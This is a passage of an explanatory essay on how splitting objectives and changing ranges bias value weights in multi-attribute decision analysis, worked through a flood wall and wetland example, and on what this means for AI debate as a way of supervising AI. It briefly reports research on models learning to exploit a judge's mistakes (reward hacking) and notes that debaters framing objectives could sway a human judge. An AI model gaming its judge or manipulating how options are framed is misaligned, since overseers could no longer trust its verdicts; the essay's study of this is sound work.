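# How splitting objectives and changing ranges shift value weights in argument and AI debate

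## What a value weight means

Multi-attribute value theory is a method for choosing between options when several objectives conflict. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set it out in 1976, and analysts have since used it often for public decisions on energy and the environment. The decision-maker scores every option on every objective, assigns each objective a value weight for how much it counts, and adds up the weighted scores for each option.

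Experiments since the late 1980s have found that the weights people give objectives depend on how the objectives are presented. People tend to give an objective more weight when it is split into several parts (splitting bias), and they adjust weights too little when the range between the worst and best outcomes changes (range insensitivity). This is a nuisance for a city planner. It is a more serious problem in AI debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, because the debaters who present the objectives are also trying to win.

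### The additive model

Suppose a city must choose between a flood wall and a restored wetland. Its three objectives are low cost, protected homes and protected nature. Each objective needs a measure, called an attribute, and each attribute needs a range, which is the span from the worst to the best level that the scoring scale covers. The table gives the ranges, the two options and one judge's weights, with scores in brackets.

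| Objective | Attribute | Worst | Best | Wall | Wetland | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | million euros | 50 | 10 | 20 (0.75) | 40 (0.25) | 0.4 |
| Protected homes | homes | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 (0.75) | 3,000 (0.50) | 0.3 |
| Protected nature | hectares | 0 | 200 | 20 (0.10) | 180 (0.90) | 0.3 |

A score runs from 0 at the worst end of the range to 1 at the best end. The scores here are linear: 20 million euros lies three quarters of the way from 50 million down to 10 million, so the wall scores 0.75 on cost. The overall value of an option x is

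V(x) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the option's level on attribute i, vᵢ turns that level into a score, and wᵢ is the weight. The weights sum to 1. For the wall this gives 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.555, and for the wetland 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.520. The wall wins narrowly.

Adding up like this is legitimate only under certain conditions. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) give two in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*. The first, mutual preferential independence, requires that the judge's ranking of levels on any group of attributes not depend on the levels of the others. The second, difference independence, requires that the value of a change on one attribute not depend on the levels of the others. For example, going from 0 to 100 hectares must be worth as much in a city with 1,000 protected homes as in one with 5,000.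 Both conditions apply only to the judge's preferences, so a wetland may protect homes by holding back water without violating either. Pöyhönen (1998) concedes in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* that independence often fails and that analysts mostly do not check it. The additive model survives because it is simple and gives the weights a fairly intuitive meaning.

### Worst to best, not importance

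An option at the worst level on every objective (50 million euros, 1,000 homes, no nature) has a value of 0. Raising nature alone to 200 hectares increases the value to 0.3. The weight on nature is the value of that change as a share of the value of making all three changes together.

In everyday talk, people call a goal important without specifying a range. Pöyhönen's example is a job-seeker who calls salary the most important goal, yet would turn down a job that pays ten Finnish marks more and is otherwise worse. These positions are consistent because ten marks is a small change, and the statement about salary did not refer to any particular change. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, describe weights as scaling factors tied to the range of each attribute. They warn that if a judge ignores the ranges, the weights may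 reflect general attitudes towards the objectives and give the analyst little information about trade-offs between them.

Since a weight applies to a range, dividing the weight by the range gives a value per unit. Nature has a weight of 0.3 over 200 hectares, or 0.0015 per hectare. Cost has a weight of 0.4 over 40 million euros, or 0.01 per million euros. One hectare is therefore worth 150,000 euros, and the same calculation gives 7,500 euros for one protected home. These are implied exchange rates, which show how much of one attribute is worth one unit of another, in natural units, given the weights.

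People can dispute an exchange rate much more easily than a weight. A council member with no opinion on whether nature should have a weight of 0.3 may well have one on paying 150,000 euros for a hectare. The whole comparison can also be made in euros. The wetland offers 160 more hectares than the wall (worth 24 million) but costs 20 million more and protects 1,000 fewer homes (worth 7.5 million). This leaves the wetland 3.5 million euros behind the wall, which is equivalent to the gap of 0.035 between their totals.

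### Ways of asking for weights

Analysts can get weights from a judge in several ways. The main difference between these methods here is whether the judge sees the range while answering.

In direct rating, the judge gives each objective a number, say out of 100. In point allocation, a similar method, the judge divides a fixed number of points among the objectives. Either method can be used without mentioning a range.

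In SMART, the simple multi-attribute rating technique, the judge picks the least important objective, the analyst gives it 10 points, and the judge rates the others against it. Each objective's weight is its points divided by the total. Marttunen and colleagues class SMART among the methods that do not explicitly consider ranges.

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a judge compares objectives in pairs, rating how much more important one is than the other on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). A calculation then turns these ratios into weights. The comparisons typically don't specify the range of outcomes on each objective.

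In swing weighting, the judge compares changes across each attribute's full range. The analyst describes an option with every attribute at its worst level and asks which attribute the judge would raise to its best level first. That change gets 100 points, and the judge rates the other changes against it. In the flood case, the judge might give 100 to cutting the cost from 50 to 10 million euros, 75 to going from 1,000 to 5,000 homes and 75 to going from 0 to 200 hectares. Dividing each score by their sum, 250, gives weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The British government's guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, treats swing weighting as the critical element of the analysis, because the ranking of options depends on the gap between the best and worst options on an attribute as well as on the attribute's importance.

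The tradeoff method also shows the range, and the judge never has to state a weight. The analyst describes two imaginary options. The first has 200 hectares of nature and everything else at its worst, so it costs 50 million euros. The second has no nature, and the analyst lowers its cost from 50 million until the judge is indifferent between the two. If that happens at 20 million, which scores 0.75, the weight on nature must be 0.75 times the weight on cost. Sun and colleagues give the general form w_k = w_B v_B(x), where B is the most important attribute, k is the attribute being compared with it, and x is the level of B at which the judge becomes indifferent. One such equation for each remaining attribute, plus the requirement that the weights sum to 1, determines all the weights. If the judge is also indifferent at 20 million when the first option has 5,000 homes and no nature, the weights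 are again 0.4 for cost and 0.3 each for nature and homes.

These methods yield different weights, although in theory they should all agree, and the range is only part of the reason. Pöyhönen found that judges tend to move away from the starting number in roughly even steps. For the same four attributes, a person might use 10, 20, 40 and 70 in SMART, then 70, 80, 90 and 100 in swing weighting. The top attribute gets half the total weight in the first case and 29% in the second. Pöyhönen attributes this to people using the numbers to express a ranking, when in theory they are ratios. The tradeoff method also depends on its starting point. In an experiment with 336 participants, Sun and colleagues found that the weights shifted with the attribute the analyst built the comparisons around.

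### Flat and hierarchical weighting

Analysts usually arrange objectives in a value tree, a diagram that divides them into sub-objectives. Suppose the city divides nature into marsh, with a range of 0 to 120 hectares, and wet meadow, with a range of 0 to 80 hectares. The judge values a hectare of marsh and a hectare of wet meadow equally.

In flat weighting, the judge weights all the lowest-level attributes at once. A consistent judge gives 0.4 to cost, 0.3 to homes, 0.18 to marsh and 0.12 to meadow. The judge doesn't weight nature directly, so its weight is defined as the sum of the marsh and meadow weights. In hierarchical weighting, the judge works one branch at a time. The same judge first gives 0.4 to cost, 0.3 to homes and 0.3 to nature, then divides nature into 0.6 for marsh and 0.4 for meadow. Multiplying these by nature's weight gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for marsh and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12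 for meadow, the same as in flat weighting.

Flat weighting becomes unwieldy when a tree has twenty attributes at the bottom. Most applications weight hierarchically because the judge then has fewer things to compare at a time. But to weight a branch such as "nature", the judge must picture everything under it going from worst to best in a single step. Marttunen and colleagues therefore recommend starting at the bottom of the tree, so that people understand the ranges better by the time they reach the top.

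### Two consistency rules

The additive model restricts how a judge's weights may shift when somebody changes the tree or the scales, but it does not determine which weights the judge should have.

The first rule is that the weights of the parts must sum to the weight of the whole. If everything starts again at its worst level, raising marsh from 0 to 120 hectares increases value by the weight on marsh, and then raising meadow from 0 to 80 increases it by the weight on meadow. The city now has 200 hectares where it had none, and in the undivided tree that change is worth the weight on nature. The change is the same and the judge has learned nothing new, so the two totals must agree. A split of 0.20 and 0.10 would satisfy the rule as well as 0.18 and 0.12 does, but 0.25 and 0.15 would not, because they sum to 0.40 instead of 0.30.

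The second rule concerns ranges. If the value scale is linear and an attribute's range grows by a factor r, the judge must multiply its weight by r before renormalising. The reason is that the judge's view of a single hectare has not changed. If the range holds r times as many hectares, going from one end to the other is worth r times as much relative to the other changes. Writing w for the old weight, the weights now sum to 1 + (r − 1)w, and dividing each by that sum brings the total back to 1. (If the value scale is curved, the right multiplier is the value of the new span divided by the value of the old one, which need not equal r.)

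If the nature scale is stretched from 200 to 400 hectares, for instance, the weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6. Dividing them by their sum, 1.3, gives 0.31, 0.23 and 0.46. A hectare is still worth 150,000 euros. The wall now scores 0.427 and the wetland 0.400, which are the old totals divided by 1.3, so the wall still ranks above the wetland. A judge who left the weight on nature at 0.3 would have halved the value of a hectare to 75,000 euros, probably without noticing.

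Adding an option can change a range. In an example from Marttunen and colleagues, a new option widens the gap between the lowest and highest cost from 100,000 to 500,000 euros. With linear values, the weight on cost should grow fivefold before renormalising. The range also depends on whether analysts choose a global scale, which runs between the worst and best possible outcomes, or a local one, which runs between the worst and best of the options being compared. The city's scale is wider than its two options require. On a local scale, the ranges would shrink to 20–40 million euros, 3,000–4,000 homes and 20–180 hectares, with multipliers of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The same judge's weights would then be 0.388 for cost, 0.146 for homes and 0.466 for nature.

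So cost has the largest weight on one scale and nature has the largest on the other, even though the judge's preferences have not changed and the wall still scores higher, now by 0.534 to 0.466. Nobody can say which objective matters most until someone fixes the ranges. Real judges break both rules, often by wide margins.

### AI debate and the judge's weights

AI debate is meant for questions that are too hard for a person to judge unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version in which two AI systems see a question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

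"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The argument that two rounds of perfect play will find the best destination assumes that the judge can rank any pair of destinations. Debate can correct the facts that go into the ranking, such as how long a passport takes, which anyone can look up, but the judge has to decide how much warmth counts against expense.

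Debate has had fairly encouraging results with human judges on questions with known answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found that people assessing claims about COVID-19 were 70.1% accurate after a debate, compared with 60.0% after a session with a single AI adviser. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific and technical topics in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the accuracy of weaker AI models serving as judges rose in some settings and fell in others. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model through debate on mathematics problems, which made it slower to learn how to exploit its judge's mistakes. All three teams could measure success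 because they had known correct answers. Kenton and colleagues add that such methods are most needed where there are none, and their examples include value judgments and trade-offs.

The flood decision is of that kind, because two debaters could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about which option is best. If the weights on cost and homes stay in the same proportion to each other, the wetland wins once the weight on nature passes about 0.33. At that weight, a hectare is valued at roughly 172,000 euros instead of 150,000. The judge cannot determine from a survey of the site whether the weight should be above or below 0.33.

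Irving and colleagues come close to this difficulty when they discuss how a debate can deal with many considerations at once. One debater summarises the considerations, the other attacks any item in the summary, and the debate then continues on that item alone. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation like addition. The value model adds weighted scores, and the procedure looks sound for the scores, since a debater who doubts the 180 hectares can demand the map. But a challenge to a weight does not lead to anything the judge could look up.

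Facts do bear on weights. A judge who learns what a marsh does for fish stocks may reasonably want more marsh. *AI safety via debate* had already raised doubts about complex moral questions, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) notes that values are entangled with a great many facts, so good argument will resolve some disagreement about weights. But the 2019 paper predicts that people would still disagree about what is good or bad even with full knowledge and unlimited time to think. It also predicts that debate will amplify whatever the judge brings to it, including bias. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) later found that changing the style of argument moved human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, even though the underlying evidence stayed the same.

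Without an answer key, it is hard to tell whether a verdict was wrong. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, so they could record who won but could not compute the judge's accuracy. In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving accepted that a test on such questions still needs some source of truth, and suggested looking for one aspect of the answer that everyone is sure of. His example was two CVs that are identical except that one name sounds white and the other black. Both deserve the same verdict, however good the candidate is. The two consistency rules allow the same kind of test for weights. Even if nobody knows the right weight for nature, it cannot depend on whether the list has one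 line for nature or separate lines for marsh and wet meadow.

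## How splitting an objective changes its weight

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked subjects to weight the attributes in value trees with three objectives. The trees varied in detail, with three to six attributes in total. Subjects gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of a tree.

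This splitting bias is the total weight a judge gives the parts of an objective minus the weight the judge gives it as a single line. If a judge gives nature 0.30 as a single line, then gives marsh 0.21 and wet meadow 0.15 when they appear separately, the bias is 0.06. The extra weight comes from cost and homes, because the weights still sum to 1.

The bias appeared with several weighting techniques. In some, such as direct rating, the judge gave each attribute a number. In others, called holistic techniques, the judge rated complete options, and the analyst calculated the attribute weights that best reproduced those ratings. Weber and colleagues found that the holistic techniques reduced the bias somewhat but did not remove it. A debate judge usually gives a verdict on whole options without stating weights, so the holistic result is probably the better guide to what would happen in a debate.

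Borcherding and von Winterfeldt (1988) studied the same question in *The effect of varying value trees on multiattribute evaluations*. They had many people work with different trees and varied which objectives were split. Marttunen and colleagues list five studies of the splitting bias from 1988 to 2008, all of which report differences between split and unsplit weights. In the latest, *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) used local residents and university students as judges in a real decision about regulating a lake and river system. They still found the bias after telling people to avoid it.

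When different people weight different trees, nobody sees both versions and works out the consistent answer. Hämäläinen and Alaja had the same people weight more than one tree, and some of the students treated the task as a calculation exercise and tried to keep the bias small. The drawback of giving each person only one tree is that researchers can compare only group averages, which led to a dispute about what the early experiments had shown.

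### Averages and individuals

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) object that an average over a large group does not describe anyone in it (*Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*). If one council member gives cost 0.8 and nature 0.2, and another gives the reverse, their average is 0.5 for each, which neither of them believes. In large groups with mixed opinions, the average weight of each objective tends towards 1/n, where n is the number of objectives. With three objectives, nature's average would be near a third. If nature were then split into marsh and meadow, making four objectives, the two together would average near a half. A reader who saw only these averages might conclude that every judge had raised the weight on nature by the same large amount.

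However, averaging can't produce a splitting bias from judges who are all consistent, because if marsh and meadow sum to nature for every judge, they also sum to nature in the average. A shift in the average beyond what chance differences between groups would cause therefore means that at least some judges were inconsistent, but it doesn't show how many were, or whether some of them shifted in the opposite direction.

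In Pöyhönen's example, objective A has two parts and objective B has four. The group gave B an average weight of 0.53 when it was undivided and an average total of 0.64 when its four parts were listed separately. One member of the group was nearly consistent, giving B 0.77 undivided and 0.79 split.

In *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001) found that dividing an attribute changed individuals' weights as well as group averages. The division could raise or lower an attribute's weight, depending on the person and the tree, and could change the order in which a person ranked the attributes.

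So the early result describes what usually happens, but it is much less reliable for predicting how one judge will respond. Someone who splits an objective before a panel of a hundred judges can be fairly confident which way the average weight will move. A single judge's weight will probably move the same way, but it may not.

### Salience, ranks and anchors

Weber and colleagues explain the bias by salience. When marsh and meadow each have a line, both come to mind easily, and the judge gives them more weight than they would get as unmentioned parts of "nature". This account also covers holistic ratings, in which the judge never assigns points to attributes, but it doesn't explain why splitting lowered the weight for some people in the later experiment.

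Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen put more emphasis on the habit of using numbers to express a ranking, which they call the unadjustment phenomenon. Pöyhönen also blamed this habit for the differences between weighting methods. A judge using swing weighting might give 100 to cost, 90 to homes and 80 to nature, so nature's weight is 80/270, or 0.30. If nature is split into marsh and meadow, the same judge continues down in steps of 10, giving 100 to cost, 90 to homes, 80 to marsh and 70 to meadow. Nature's total weight is then 150/340, or 0.44.

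To stay consistent, the judge would have needed to divide the original 80 points, giving perhaps 48 to marsh and 32 to meadow. Those numbers look odd next to 100 and 90, and people tend not to choose them. The analyst then normalises the scores by dividing each one by the total, which lowers the weights of the other objectives. Cost still has 100 points, but its weight has fallen from 0.37 to 0.29.

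In some methods, the judge only ranks the objectives. One of these, a variant of SMART called SMARTER, gives each position in the ranking a fixed weight, which is the average of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. The weights are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 for three objectives, and 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06 for four. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen show that such a method produces biased weights even when the judge is completely consistent.

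In the flood case, suppose two judges both put cost first, but the first ranks homes just above nature and the second ranks nature just above homes. With three lines, SMARTER gives nature a weight of 0.11 for the first judge and 0.28 for the second. With four lines, both judges rank cost first, then homes, then marsh, then meadow, since each part of nature is smaller than the whole. Nature's total is now 0.21 for both. The split nearly doubles nature's weight for the first judge and cuts it by a quarter for the second, although neither has changed their mind. Rank-like numbers can therefore explain why a weight falls after a split, which salience cannot.

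Another explanation is that people start from equal weights and adjust too little towards their real preferences, a habit psychologists call anchor-and-adjust. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) built a model on this conjecture in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*. In their model, the judge starts by dividing the weight equally among the attributes in each group of the tree. Splitting an objective into two attributes in the same group lowers the starting share of each attribute in that group, but the objective then gets two shares instead of one.

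Jacobi and Hobbs tested the anchor-and-adjust model on employees of an electric utility, who weighted environmental and economic attributes of plans for expanding the electricity system. Each employee weighted the attributes twice, once from a flat list and once through a hierarchical procedure. The differences between the two sets of weights fitted the model. Comparing each person's two sets gives better evidence than a group average, but it isn't decisive, because a judge who uses rank-like numbers would also produce a gap between flat and hierarchical weights.

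No single explanation covers all the results. Anchoring on equal weights always raises the total weight of a split objective in a flat list. Like salience, it therefore has trouble explaining the judges who gave the split objective less total weight, unless they were simply inconsistent from one occasion to the next. Rank-like scoring of attributes can explain those judges, but it explains less about holistic ratings, where nobody scores the attributes. The causes may well operate together. Marttunen and colleagues mention range insensitivity as another possible cause, since each part of a split objective usually covers a smaller change than the whole.

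Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, treat the splitting bias as one case of partition dependence, the tendency to spread any quantity fairly evenly over the categories presented. The same tendency affects probabilities. People tend to give flooding a higher probability when a list names river floods and storm surges separately, an effect known as unpacking. An analyst can check that probability against flood records, but there is no record of correct value weights. Splitting events also affects choices between gambles. Guhling and Römeis (2026) found that a simple split made people about 19.5 percentage points more likely to choose the option that did better in the split event.

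### Splitting nature in the flood decision

A simplified form of the anchor-and-adjust model is enough to show when a split changes a decision. Let w be the weight that reflects the judge's real preferences, n the number of lines on the list, and L the strength of the pull towards equal weights. Then

elicited weight = (1 − L) w + L/n

If L is 0, the judge reports w exactly, and if L is 1, the judge gives every line the same weight whatever they prefer. A judge with L = 0.3 has moved 70% of the way from equal weights to their own.

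In the flood case, the judge's real weights are 0.4 for cost and 0.3 each for homes and nature. Suppose the list of objectives now splits nature into marsh (0 to 120 hectares) and wet meadow (0 to 80 hectares). The wall would leave the city with 12 hectares of marsh and 8 of meadow, and the wetland would give it 108 and 72. These figures add up to the old totals of 20 and 180, and each option scores the same on both parts as it did on nature as a whole. A judge with no pull towards equal weights therefore reaches the same result with either list. The table shows the results at L = 0.3.

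| | Cost | Homes | Nature in total | Wall's lead | Euros per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real preferences | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.035 | 150,000 |
| Nature on one line | 0.380 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.020 | 163,000 |
| Nature on two lines | 0.355 | 0.285 | 0.360 | −0.039 | 203,000 |

Splitting nature from one line into two raises the implied exchange rate by about 40,000 euros a hectare, and the wall, which wins with one line, loses with two. The two-line weights also favour meadow over marsh, although the judge values a hectare of each equally. Marsh gets 0.201 for 120 hectares, or roughly 189,000 euros a hectare, and meadow gets 0.159 for 80, or roughly 224,000. Meadow gains more because its real weight, 0.12, is further below the equal share of 0.25 than marsh's is.

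The same calculation works for any L. The wall scores 0.50 more than the wetland on cost, 0.25 more on homes and 0.80 less on nature. With completely equal weights on three lines, its lead would be (0.50 + 0.25 − 0.80)/3, or about −0.017. On four lines, nature would hold half the weight, and the lead would be −0.2125. The actual lead lies on a straight line between 0.035 at L = 0 and one of these values at L = 1:

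One line for nature: lead = 0.035 − 0.052L

Two lines for nature: lead = 0.035 − 0.248L

The wetland overtakes the wall at L = 0.68 with one line and at L = 0.14 with two. Splitting the line therefore changes the winner from the wall to the wetland only for judges whose L is between 0.14 and 0.68.

Pöyhönen's example gives a rough idea of how large L can be. Splitting A into two parts and B into four changes B's equal share from 1/2 to 4/6, so under the formula B's weight should rise by L/6. The group average rose by 0.11, which implies an average L of about 0.66. The near-consistent member's weight rose by 0.02, which implies an L of about 0.12. Rounding in the published weights could move either estimate by up to 0.06. A judge with the group's average L would choose the wetland only after the split, while the near-consistent member would probably choose the wall both times. This is only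 one comparison, and the formula counts any shift caused by rank-like numbers or salience as anchoring. Still, it suggests that the middle of the range from 0.14 to 0.68 is plausible.

Dividing an objective further has diminishing effects. If somebody splits one line of n into k parts, its total weight rises by

L × (k/(n + k − 1) − 1/n)

Starting from three lines, this is 0.17L for two parts, 0.27L for three and 0.33L for four. Splitting a line into two parts therefore has half the effect of splitting it into four.

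Jacobi and Hobbs also use their model in reverse, to estimate the weights that people would have given without the pull toward equal shares. They needed two sets of weights from each employee because, in the simplified formula, many combinations of the real weight w and the pull's strength L would fit a single set. Suppose a judge gives nature a total weight of 0.36 in a flat list and 0.31 at the top level of a hierarchy. Nature's equal share is 1/2 in the flat list, where it has two of the four lines, and 1/3 at the top of the hierarchy. These shares differ by 1/6, so the gap of 0.05 between the judge's weights must equal L/6, which makes L 0.3. Removing the pull from the top-level weight gives w = (0.31 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.3.

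They also compare how the elicited and corrected weights rank the expansion plans, and calculate value losses. A value loss is the value, measured with the corrected weights, that a decision-maker gives up by choosing the option the elicited weights favour. In the flood case, a judge with L = 0.3 and a split list would choose the wetland, worth 0.520, over the wall, worth 0.555. The loss is 0.035, equivalent to 3.5 million euros at the judge's own exchange rate. The loss cannot exceed the amount by which the bias moves the wall's lead, which is 0.074 here (from 0.035 to −0.039). It is therefore small when the bias barely moves the lead, and zero when one option is so far ahead that even a large bias leaves it on top.

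The corrected weights are only as reliable as the conjecture behind them. If part of the gap between a person's two sets of weights has another cause, the calculation will still produce a value for L and a set of corrected weights. We can't check these against the utility employees' true preferences, because no independent record of those preferences exists.

### Why the procedure matters

All of this assumes a flat list of objectives. In hierarchical weighting, nature is one of three top-level objectives, however many sub-objectives it has. Under the formula, a judge with L = 0.3 gives nature a weight of 0.31 both before and after the split, and marsh and meadow divide that weight between them.

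The pull towards equal weights can still cause errors here, when a judge divides weight between the main objectives. Marttunen and colleagues describe a tree with two main objectives, A with two sub-objectives and B with five, and suppose that all seven sub-objectives matter equally. Each should get a weight of 1/7, or 0.143, so B should get 2.5 times as much weight as A. To arrive at that ratio, a judge must keep in mind how many sub-objectives each main objective has and what ranges they cover. If the judge starts from an even division between A and B and has an L of 0.3, B gets 0.65 instead of 0.71. Each sub-objective under B then gets 0.13, while each one under A gets 0.175.

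Marttunen and colleagues call this the asymmetry bias. In a flat list, an objective with many parts tends to get too much weight in total. In a lopsided tree with hierarchical weighting, each of those parts tends to get too little. A reluctance to depart from equal weights can produce both results, because the judge divides the weight among all the parts in a flat list, but among the main objectives and within each one in a tree. Hobbs and Meier, whom Marttunen and colleagues cite, give the related reason that people avoid very high or very low weights for main objectives, which leaves too little weight to divide among many parts.

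Marttunen and colleagues, citing the individual-level experiment, note that the ordinary splitting bias can also occur in hierarchical weighting. If salience contributes to the bias, a judge who sees five sub-objectives under nature while weighting the top-level objectives may give nature more weight than a judge who sees none.

Borcherding and von Winterfeldt found that an objective weighted hierarchically also gets more weight when it is placed higher in the tree, and later experiments had similar results. Suppose the city's tree has two branches, cost and public benefits, with homes and nature under the second. The judge's real weights for the branches are 0.4 and 0.6. With L = 0.3, the judge gives 0.43 to cost and 0.57 to benefits, and divides the benefits equally, so nature gets 0.285. If the analyst removes the benefits heading and lists all three objectives at the top, nature rises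 to 0.31 and cost falls to 0.38. Nature gains weight because its equal share rises from a quarter, which was half of the benefits branch's half, to a third.

Jacobi and Hobbs explain the effect of level in this way. Another explanation is that the top of a tree usually has fewer objectives, so each one gets a larger share when the weights are normalised. The two explanations are hard to separate because an equal share depends on the number of objectives in the group.

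Hierarchical weighting also spreads the final weights more widely. Stillwell, von Winterfeldt and John (1987) compared it with flat weighting in *Comparing Hierarchical and Nonhierarchical Weighting Methods for Eliciting Multiattribute Value Models*. Marttunen and colleagues report that hierarchical weights had the higher variance in this experiment and in the two others that made the comparison. This is partly because the analyst multiplies fractions down the tree, so an attribute with a modest share of a modest branch ends up with a very small weight, while an attribute alone at the top level keeps its full weight. Neither method is neutral, so readers need to know how the analyst asked for the weights before they can infer a judge's preferences from them.

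### Sixty-one real decisions

Most of the experiments used students and hypothetical choices with few objectives. To look for the same patterns in practice, Marttunen and colleagues collected 61 published applications of multi-criteria analysis from 25 countries. Water management and energy planning were the most common subjects. The trees had from 3 to 51 lowest-level objectives, with an average of about 15. The applications contained 230 weight profiles, each a single set of weights from a person or group.

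To study the shape of the trees, the researchers examined 103 weight profiles from 23 cases with uneven branches. For each profile, they compared the average weight of sub-objectives in the smallest and largest branches. The smallest branch had the higher average in 71% of profiles. In 32% of them, the two branches had roughly equal total weights, so a branch with four times as many sub-objectives gave each one about a quarter as much weight on average.

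This does not test the flat-list effect, because only one of the articles says its judges weighted all the lowest-level objectives at once. Eight don't make the procedure clear, and the rest used hierarchical weighting. If anything, the 71% supports what Marttunen and colleagues called the asymmetry bias.

Even for that purpose, the evidence is weaker than it appears, because normalisation alone produces some of the same pattern. Weights sum to 1, so dividing a branch into more pieces leaves less for each piece. A consistent judge in the flood case gives 0.4 to cost, which has no sub-objectives, and an average of 0.15 to marsh and meadow. Those weights would count towards the 71%, although they contain no bias. Value theory does not require each entry in a hectare-by-hectare breakdown of nature to have as much weight as the whole of cost.

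Marttunen and colleagues also checked where the highest-weighted lowest-level objective fell in each profile. In 20 profiles, it was outside the branch with the highest-weighted main objective, and in 17 of those 20 it was in the smallest branch. The same arithmetic applies here, since a medium-weight branch with two objectives can easily contain a larger single weight than a heavy branch with eight. Separating bias from arithmetic would require weights from the same people for a differently shaped tree, but the published cases provide only one tree each.

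In their data, cost had an average weight of 0.15 as a main objective and 0.10 as a sub-objective. This fits the experiments on moving objectives up the tree, but analysts may also put cost at the top in decisions where money matters more. Environmental objectives as a whole had an average weight of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for economic ones, and the trees contained more of them (an average of 5.7 at the lowest level, against 3.1). Marttunen and colleagues think splitting bias may explain part of the difference at most, since hierarchical weighting doesn't feed the number of sub-objectives directly into the weight of a branch. They think the choice of participants mattered most, because many stakeholders had strong environmental concerns and few would have had to pay for the projects.

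The sample has other limits. The researchers chose the cases to cover a range of tree sizes, and included 14 Finnish and Swiss cases that they already knew. Some cases had a single weight profile and one had 25, so a few analysts and groups strongly influenced the percentages.

### The missing preference for equal weights

One result from the 61 cases seems to count against the anchor-and-adjust model. If judges start from equal weights and adjust too little, their final weights should be closer together than their real preferences warrant. Marttunen and colleagues looked for this equalising bias in 96 profiles with two to four main objectives and found no sign of it. The lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43. The lowest weight was more than 80% of the highest in only 5% of profiles.

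This is good evidence that judges don't simply give everything the same weight, but much weaker evidence that they don't compress their weights part of the way toward equal. Suppose a judge reports weights of 0.15, 0.42 and 0.43 for three objectives. If L is 0.3, the real weights are about 0.07, 0.46 and 0.47. The reported weights are clearly unequal, even though the judge has about doubled the weight of the least important objective. To detect this, researchers would need to know the real weights or get a second set from the same person. Jacobi and Hobbs had a second set, but the 61 cases generally did not.

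Marttunen and colleagues cite Weber and colleagues' experiment as evidence against equalising, because the ratio between the largest and smallest weight grew considerably as the number of objectives increased. But splitting creates smaller things to weight, so the ratio should grow even for a judge with a moderate pull towards equality. In the flood case with L = 0.3, the ratio between the judge's reported weights rises from 1.2 with three lines to 2.2 with four, while the ratio between the real weights rises from 1.3 to 3.3. The reported weights are still too close together, even though their ratio has grown.

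A later experiment did find the bias. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, had 146 university students use five methods to weight the attributes of different ways of travelling by public transport. SMART, swing weighting and point allocation showed more equalising than AHP and the best-worst method, in which the judge compares every attribute with the most and least important ones. Organising the attributes into a hierarchy reduced the equalising in all five methods.

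These conditions partly reconcile the experiment with the 61 cases. Nearly all the cases used hierarchies and a third used AHP, so they relied heavily on the arrangements in which Rezaei and colleagues found less equalising. The participants also differed. Marttunen and colleagues suggest that people may lean more towards equal weights when they have little interest in a decision and no clear preferences. This is more likely to be true of a student in an experiment than of someone whose river the decision affects.

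There is also some direct evidence of compression. *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) describes an earlier experiment by Rezaei that used a problem whose correct weights could be calculated. Subjects using SMART and swing weighting gave too much weight to the less important attributes and too little to the more important ones. The formula predicts this pattern when L is above 0, though some of the error may have come from reading the graphs that subjects had to estimate from.

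## Why weights fail to follow the range

The winner can also change while the list of objectives stays the same. Suppose a consultant adds a third plan to the city's choice, a pumping scheme that costs 90 million euros, protects 3,000 homes and leaves 20 hectares of nature. Nobody would choose it, because the wall protects more homes and leaves as much nature for 70 million less. But to include it, the analyst extends the top of the cost scale from 50 to 90 million euros, which doubles the range from 40 to 80 million.

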